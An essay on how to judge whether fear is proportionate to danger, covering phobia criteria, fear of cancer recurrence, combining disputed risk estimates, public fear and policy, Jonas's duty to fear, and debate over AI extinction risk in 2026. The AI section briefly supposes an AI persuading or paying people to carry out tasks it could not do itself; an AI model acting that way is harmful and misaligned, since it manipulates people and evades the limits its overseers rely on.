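Psychiatrists face a version of this problem when they diagnose a specific phobia, which is a strong and lasting fear of a particular thing, such as dogs, heights or injections. *Validation of the Turkish version of the Phobic Stimuli Response Scales* quotes the American Psychological Association's dictionary, which calls a phobia an "irrational" fear. The diagnostic criteria are meant to be more precise.

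Most clinicians in the United States use the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). SAMHSA's *DSM-IV to DSM-5 Specific Phobia Comparison* (2016) compares the criteria in its fourth and fifth editions. To be diagnosed with a specific phobia under DSM-IV, a patient had to recognise that the fear was "excessive or unreasonable". DSM-5, published in 2013, dropped this requirement and instead requires the fear to be "out of proportion to the actual danger" and to the person's social and cultural context.

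The older rule nearly required a recalcitrant fear, since patients had to consider their own fear excessive. Ben would have met it, because he knows that his terror is too strong for the risk. Ann would not, because she considers her terror perfectly reasonable. Under the same rule, a man who never left his house because he was convinced that every dog would attack him did not have a phobia, although he was worse informed than other patients and needed help at least as much. Under DSM-5, the clinician decides whether the fear is excessive. The American Psychiatric Association explained that people with these disorders often overestimate the danger, and that older people often attribute their phobic fears to age.

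The newer rule compares a patient's fear with the actual danger, not with the patient's evidence. It therefore treats Ann and Ben alike, since both are much more frightened than a one-in-1,000 risk merits. The rule is a reasonable way to decide who needs help, but the clinician still has to find out whether the patient needs better information, treatment for the fear, or both.

Being too frightened of one operation is not the same as having a phobia. Under DSM-5, the object or situation must almost always provoke the fear, and the person must avoid it or endure it with intense fear. The fear typically lasts six months or more, which should exclude many people who have merely heard something false and would change their minds if corrected. It must also cause significant distress or interfere with work, social life or something else important. A disproportionate fear that does neither is not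 a disorder. For example, a woman who lives far from the sea may have an overwhelming fear of sharks that hardly ever troubles her.

The World Health Organization's classification, ICD-11, has a similar rule. According to *Taxonomy of anxiety disorders*, the fear must be out of proportion to the actual risk, given accepted cultural norms and the conditions in which the person normally lives, and must have lasted at least several months.

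These two allowances for context differ in whether the danger itself changes. PsychDB's *Specific Phobia* gives the example that fear of the dark may be reasonable where there is ongoing violence. The violence makes the dark more dangerous, so the fear may not be disproportionate at all. Cultural norms can explain a fear without changing the danger. If everyone in a village greatly overestimates the danger of a local snake, a villager who shares their fear has learned it in the ordinary way. It would be strange to say that she has a disorder, even though her belief about the snake is false.

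### Fear that cancer will come back

A clinician can easily tell that terror of a house spider is out of proportion, but will find it much harder to judge a cancer survivor's fear of recurrence, because cancer quite often returns. Van de Wal, Gielissen and colleagues (2015), in *Study protocol of the SWORD-study*, report that more than a third of survivors have a high level of this fear. *Protocol of a randomized controlled trial of the fear of recurrence therapy* reports that up to 49% have clinically significant fear, and links such fear to distress, a lower quality of life and more use of medical services.

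In 2016, a group of researchers and clinicians proposed a definition of clinical-level fear of cancer recurrence. Its criteria were constant preoccupation or intrusive thoughts, unhelpful ways of coping, excessive distress, trouble with everyday life and difficulty making plans. These criteria do not compare the fear with the patient's chance of recurrence. Suppose one survivor has a 5% chance of recurrence and another has a 40% chance, and both lie awake most nights and have stopped planning more than a month ahead. Both would reach the clinical level. Perhaps only the first woman's fear is too strong for the danger, but a therapist could offer both women the same treatment because the fear is harming both.

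Researchers usually measure fear of recurrence with a questionnaire. To join a trial of the ConquerFear therapy, survivors had to score at least 13 out of 36 on a severity scale. The scale includes questions about how worried people are, how much of the day they spend thinking about recurrence, and whether they believe they are at risk. A high score can therefore reflect a pessimistic estimate, an excessive reaction, or an accurate estimate of a bad prognosis. Researchers would have to ask further questions to tell survivors like Ann from survivors like Ben.

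*Conquer fear* (Butow, Bell and colleagues, 2013) sets out the plan for the trial. The therapy makes little attempt to change patients' estimates of their risk. *Study protocol for the evaluation of Fear-Less*, which describes a later programme that includes ConquerFear, lists five individual sessions with a psychologist, each about an hour long. Patients begin by discussing how cancer has changed their lives, what they value and what goals they want to set. In the second session, they consider how earlier experiences, such as past traumas, affect what recurrence means to them, and start a daily exercise in shifting their attention. The third introduces "detached mindfulness", or noticing a thought such as "it's back" without judging it or reacting to it. The fourth covers symptoms that might indicate a recurrence. Patients also practise at home between sessions.

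The trial, published in 2017, included 222 people who had finished treatment for breast cancer, bowel cancer or melanoma. Some received ConquerFear and the others learned relaxation techniques. Fear fell more in the ConquerFear group, and that group was still doing better six months later. Both groups saw a therapist, so sympathetic attention is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Other trials have varied the form of treatment. Van de Wal and colleagues planned to recruit 104 very fearful survivors of breast, prostate or bowel cancer and compare usual care with cognitive behaviour therapy, in which patients work on unhelpful thoughts and habits. The therapy sessions were partly in person and partly online, and fear fell more among patients who had them than among those who received only usual care. The Canadian trial in *Protocol of a randomized controlled trial of the fear of recurrence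 therapy* brought together women who had had breast or gynaecological cancer, in groups of seven to nine, for six weekly two-hour sessions. The comparison groups met equally often for ordinary mutual support. Lyhne, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Study protocol*, adapted ConquerFear for Danish survivors of bowel cancer, who work through it online with a therapist's guidance. They added the therapist because self-guided programmes had shown limited benefits.

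Tauber, O'Toole and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Psychological Intervention on Fear of Cancer Recurrence*, pooled the controlled trials then available and found a small average benefit. Newer therapies that change how people respond to worrying thoughts, as ConquerFear does, had somewhat larger effects than traditional ones that focus on the content of the thoughts. That is roughly what one would expect if most of these patients, like Ben, already had a fair idea of their chances, because disputing their estimates would not have helped much.

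Evidence from ConquerFear also supports this. In a later analysis, the researchers found that part of the benefit went along with a fall in intrusive thoughts and a change in patients' beliefs about worry, such as the belief that it is uncontrollable or that it keeps them safe. So the therapy may have worked partly by changing beliefs, though these were beliefs about worrying rather than about cancer. The analysis can't show which change came first, since people who become less afraid for any reason would probably also have fewer intrusive thoughts.

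There is less evidence about behaviour. Some survivors examine themselves for lumps several times a day, and others avoid their check-ups. Either habit could keep the fear going, the first by reminding them of cancer and the second by depriving them of good news. To find out what reduces the fear, researchers could record patients' risk estimates, attention and checking every week and see which of them changes before the fear does. They could also give each part of the therapy to a separate group. The Canadian trial at least measures how likely the women think recurrence is, as well as how afraid they are. If their fear falls while their estimates stay the same, the therapy cannot have worked by making them more optimistic.

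A therapist also has to be careful about which behaviour to discourage. A survivor who examines herself ten times a day gains very little from the last nine checks, but one who stops looking may miss a recurrence that doctors could have treated early. The session on symptoms teaches survivors which signs to report and which aches they can ignore. A survivor can use that information whether her chance of recurrence is 5% or 40%, and whether or not she is still afraid.

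## How should fear be judged when the size of the risk is disputed?

Ann's doctor could correct her estimate because the hospital had reliable figures. Many dangers have no such figures. Ingrid lives below an old dam, and two engineers have estimated the chance that it will burst within ten years, one at 10% and the other at 0.1%. Both are experienced, and Ingrid has no reason to trust one more than the other. She has started to lie awake whenever it rains, and her neighbour calls this excessive.

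To show that he is right, he has to compare her fear with the danger, and the engineers disagree about how great the danger is. Lying awake seems a restrained response to a one-in-ten chance of a flood that could kill her. If the chance is one in a thousand, he may have a point.

Some reactions would be open to criticism either way. If Ingrid were more frightened than even a 10% chance merits, she would be too frightened whichever engineer is right. If she believed the first engineer only because his estimate matched how she already felt, her belief would be poorly grounded. But because one estimate is 100 times the other, many reactions would be reasonable under one estimate but not the other.

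### Combining two estimates

Ingrid could split the difference. The plain average of 10% and 0.1% is 5.05%. Some forecasters would average the odds geometrically instead. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the geometric average of two numbers is the square root of their product. For the dam, this gives:

- first engineer's odds: 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.1111
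- second engineer's odds: 0.001 / 0.999 = 0.001001
- geometric average: √(0.1111 × 0.001001) = 0.01055
- as a probability: 0.01055 / 1.01055 = 1.04%

The plain average is nearly five times as high, although both methods treat the engineers equally. Suppose a flood would do Ingrid 100 units of harm, while moving house would do her 2 units of harm and remove the danger. Her expected harm from staying is 5.05 units on the first method and 1.04 on the second, so she should move if she uses the plain average and stay if she uses the other method. If fear should be roughly proportional to expected harm, the plain average also justifies nearly five times as much fear.

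The methods differ because a high estimate dominates a plain average. If the second engineer lowered his estimate from 0.1% to 0.001%, the plain average would barely change, but the geometric average would fall from 1% to about 0.1%. If one expert put the chance at exactly zero, the geometric average would be zero, whatever the other estimates were. This is a serious drawback, since experts sometimes rule out things that later happen.

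The right method depends on why the engineers disagree. They may differ only about which clay the builders used, while agreeing that the risk is 10% with one clay and 0.1% with the other. If Ingrid thinks the two clays are equally likely, the plain average of the two risks is exactly right.

Now suppose the engineers inspected different parts of the dam and each found independent evidence. Ingrid then needs to know how likely they thought a failure was before they looked. If both had started at 0.1%, the second engineer learned nothing, while the first found something alarming, so she should accept 10%. If both had started at 10%, only the second learned anything, and she should accept 0.1%. If both had started at 1%, they found strong evidence in opposite directions, which almost cancels out and leaves a risk of about 1.1%.

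Ville Satopää and colleagues reported in 2014 that combining forecasts by averaging the logarithms of the odds, then making the result more extreme, outperformed plain averaging on questions about world politics. Researchers could compare the methods because those questions had answers within months. They have few dam failures to check forecasts against, and no such record for a disaster that has never happened.

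Ingrid should therefore ask the engineers why they disagree before she averages their estimates. If they disagree about the clay, somebody can drill into the dam and check it. Until then, her neighbour can't show that her fear is too strong by choosing the average that suits him.

### Should public fear influence policy?

Governments face a similar problem when much of the population is afraid. Nuclear power is the standard example. Many people fear reactors far more than coal, although Our World in Data, a research website, estimates that coal causes hundreds of times as many deaths as nuclear power per unit of electricity, even including the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima.

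Sunstein thinks that fears like this often reflect probability neglect and should not guide policy. A government that followed them would spend heavily on vivid dangers and overlook less vivid ones that kill more people. If it closed reactors and burned coal instead, it would repeat the mistake of travellers who drove long distances because they were afraid to fly. Sunstein wants officials to compare costs and benefits and to tell people the facts. He accepts that public fear is itself a harm, though not evidence about reactors, so if information doesn't relieve it, reducing even a tiny risk might be worth the money.

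The psychologist Paul Slovic doubts that the public has simply misjudged the odds. *Perception of Risk*, his 1987 article in *Science*, describes surveys in which several groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it twentieth. Yet the students and League members also estimated that nuclear power caused fewer deaths in an average year than anything else on the list.

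Slovic found that experts' ratings of risk closely followed the number of deaths, while other people's also reflected how much dread a danger inspired, whether those exposed could control it, and whether it could kill many people at once or harm future generations. He concluded that the public's idea of risk is richer than the experts' and that officials should take it seriously.

Some of these features do seem to make a danger worse. A flood that destroyed Ingrid's town would not only kill people but also leave the survivors without their neighbours, schools and jobs. It may also be unfair that people near a reactor bear the risk while people far away use the electricity. Control is a less convincing example. Drivers feel more in control than airline passengers, but that feeling doesn't protect them from other drivers.

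Sunstein can also reply that dread may result from neglecting probability rather than being a separate reason for concern. When Slovic and colleagues asked people how many deaths nuclear power would cause in a disastrous year, many gave enormous numbers. If they greatly overestimated how likely such a year was, their risk ratings reflected a factual mistake as well as concern about catastrophe.

In *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* (2008), the legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that a fear expresses a person's values, because it involves a judgement about what a danger means for the kind of society she wants. He rejects the assumption that emotion mainly interferes with weighing costs and benefits. For example, people who care strongly about equality and distrust big industry tend to fear nuclear power, while those who admire private enterprise or think society needs clear lines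 of authority tend to fear it less.

Kahan and colleagues tested a related idea with more than 1,800 Americans, most of whom knew little about nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials. Among those who received no information about its risks and benefits, opinions differed little according to people's values, but those who read a short, balanced description were sharply divided along these lines. If their disagreement had come only from ignorance, the description should have brought them closer together. In another experiment, people with individualistic or hierarchical values were more willing to believe a report on global warming if it recommended nuclear power than if it recommended limits on pollution.

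These results suggest that publishing better figures will not always calm people. But they also show how values can distort beliefs. The chance of a meltdown does not depend on what anyone thinks of big companies, and recommending nuclear power does not make the evidence for global warming stronger. Sunstein argued in *Misfearing* (2006), a reply to an earlier version of Kahan's argument, that governments should respond to people's values but not to their factual errors.

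A person's fear may reflect both an estimate of the odds and a judgment about how much fear the danger merits, which makes the two hard to separate. One way to do it is to ask people to suppose that a particular estimate is correct. If an egalitarian and an individualist accept the same chance of a meltdown and the egalitarian is still more afraid, they may disagree about how much fear the danger merits. She may think, for example, that the reactor's owners would escape the consequences of an accident, and more safety data won't settle that. If the difference in their fear disappears, their disagreement was about the odds.

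Even a fear that expresses someone's values need not decide policy, because the policy would also affect people with different values.

### Can people have a duty to be afraid?

The philosopher Hans Jonas worried more about a fear that people lack. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he argued that modern technology lets people harm those who will live long after them, but that their feelings respond mainly to those nearby. He thought that pollution and the exhaustion of resources threatened future generations even more than nuclear war did, because preventing them would require industrial societies to change their whole way of life. Since fear for future generations does not arise by itself, he concluded that people have a duty to seek it out "by an effort of reason and imagination".

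Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, asks what it means to say that we ought to fear something. It might mean that the fear fits its object, that it is useful, or that a virtuous person would feel it. Jonas believed we ought to fear for the future in all three senses. He thought that the future really did look terrible, that fear would move people to act, and that a person of good character would be open to such fear.

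Ferguson argues that his demand goes further. Someone could agree that fear for future generations would be fitting, useful and admirable without accepting that they must try to make themselves afraid. Ferguson's modern example is the activist Greta Thunberg, who told the World Economic Forum in 2019, "I want you to panic." Ferguson understands her as demanding that her listeners feel fear, not just telling them that fear would be accurate or helpful.

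One objection is that people can't be afraid on command, so they can't have a duty to be. Ferguson replies that fear, on Aristotle's account, involves imagining some coming evil, and people have some control over what they imagine. A driver who once narrowly avoided a crash at a junction can deliberately picture it whenever she returns there. Ferguson therefore interprets Jonas as demanding that people try to imagine the evil. On this reading, someone who tries hard to picture the lives of people in 200 years and still feels nothing would have done what Jonas asked.

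Ferguson adds that such demands put pressure on people to share a group's feelings. If a friend says that everyone at work is angry about the conditions and that you should be too, you have at least some reason to ask whether your calm is a mistake. But you would then ask whether anger is fitting, useful or virtuous, so those standards would still decide the matter. Jonas would also have to explain why anyone should try to be afraid. He would probably answer that future people are in danger and that fear would lead us to protect them. Ferguson seems right that such demands are not themselves claims about fit, usefulness or virtue, but they may depend on such claims for their authority.

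Fritz argues that fitting emotions are not optional. If so, fear of a serious danger to future generations is called for simply because it is fitting. It still doesn't follow that anyone has to try to produce that fear.

Ferguson also objects to Jonas's own argument. People might be able to care about future generations through calm reasoning, and fear can paralyse them instead of moving them to act. Jonas also does not explain whether children should be afraid or how much fear anyone should feel.

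How much fear is reasonable is especially hard to judge when the risk is uncertain. Ingrid, like Grace on her flight, can picture the disaster just as vividly whatever its probability. Jonas himself called fear a useful "first word" rather than the last, and acknowledged that what people fear most may not be what most deserves fear. The duty he proposed could make people notice a danger they had ignored, but they would still need another way to find out how large it is.

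### Fear of AI in autumn 2026

In *Fears about technology causing extinction are not unprecedented*, Capelouto (2026) draws parallels between old newspaper debates about nuclear power and the current debate about AI, but accepts that the comparison has limits. One difference is that researchers can count the deaths from past reactor accidents, whereas there is no such record for human extinction.

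In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans in the next decade above 10%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed. Cantrill, who builds computers, disputes the figure in *The contagion of fear* (2026), arguing that engineering takes more than intelligence, that robots cannot yet do the physical work, and that machines have only the physical powers people give them. Sharp adds in *Some of All Fears* (2026) that launching nuclear weapons requires several people and that a weapon capable of killing billions would be very hard to make. These are reasons to lower the estimate, although an AI might persuade or pay people to do tasks it could not do itself.

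Both sides also appealed to past predictions. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) argues that people who dismissed AI as hype have been wrong for a decade, while those who now warn of catastrophe have repeatedly been right. Sharp had already argued against the warnings in September by pointing out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among the researchers who thought GPT-2, a language model from 2019, was too dangerous to release. Bregman's comparison is good evidence about how quickly AI improves but weaker evidence about extinction. It also does little to discredit Sharp, who expects self-improving AI systems soon.

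Cantrill worries that the number of frightened experts has become a kind of evidence. If ten engineers told Ingrid the risk was 10% because they had all read the same report, she would have one reason to believe it rather than ten. LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, notes that established companies could use the alarm to win regulations that keep out competitors. That is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't show that they are false, and it applies less to someone who has resigned.

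People who accept the same probability can still disagree about how frightened to be. Bregman recommends panic, while Sharp calls anxiety about AI rational but the public conversation absurd. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, suspect that films make fear of AI stronger than it should be. They call AI a "charismatic" threat because everyone can picture Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. They distinguish intrinsic causes of worry, such as new evidence, from extrinsic ones, such as a gripping film. They also borrow Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", so too much worry about Skynet may leave too little for climate change.

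Agar and Vilaça do not estimate the risk from AI, so they can't show that people worry about it too much. They accept that a film about climate change may have brought worry closer to the right level, and *Terminator* might have done the same for AI.

The claim that fear of AI is already extreme also rests on weak evidence. Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI Than a Loved One Getting Cancer*, an article on the news site Futurism, reports on Chapman University's annual Survey of American Fears. Chapman's researchers questioned 1,221 adults in April 2026. The Japanese site カラパイア, in *アメリカ人が恐れるものトップ10、AIへの不安が初めてランクイン* (2026), lists the shares who feared each outcome:

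| Fear | Share |
|---|---|
| AI harming politics | 51.9% |
| A loved one becoming seriously ill | 51.8% |
| A loved one dying | 50.6% |
| AI harming the economy | 49.7% |

The first two figures differ by about one person in the sample, and fewer people feared AI's effect on the economy than feared for their families. Chapman University's *What are Americans really afraid of?* (2025) explains that the ranking counts people who are "afraid" or "very afraid", so it doesn't show which fear is stronger. Neither AI item was about extinction. AI's first appearance in the top ten is not clear evidence of rising fear either. A year earlier, according to Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), 49.2% feared AI replacing people at work, which would have been enough for eighth place in 2026.

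Other writers argue about what the fear would lead people to do. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, urges readers to be afraid and regulate aggressively. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warns that people who blindly believe predictions of extinction will miss dangers such as economic upheaval. Neither claim establishes how large the risk is. Someone could accept Coxon's estimate and still expect frightened politicians to write bad laws, or reject it and still welcome regulation.

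Cantrill's example of harmful fear is a prank from his student days. He and some friends told a crowded computer room that a virus was spreading, and people switched off their machines and lost their work. Their fear was arguably warranted, since they had some reason to trust computer science students, but it was unfitting because there was no virus. Cantrill concludes that experts must be especially careful when they raise an alarm. But if there had been a virus, keeping quiet to avoid a panic could also have led people to lose their work.
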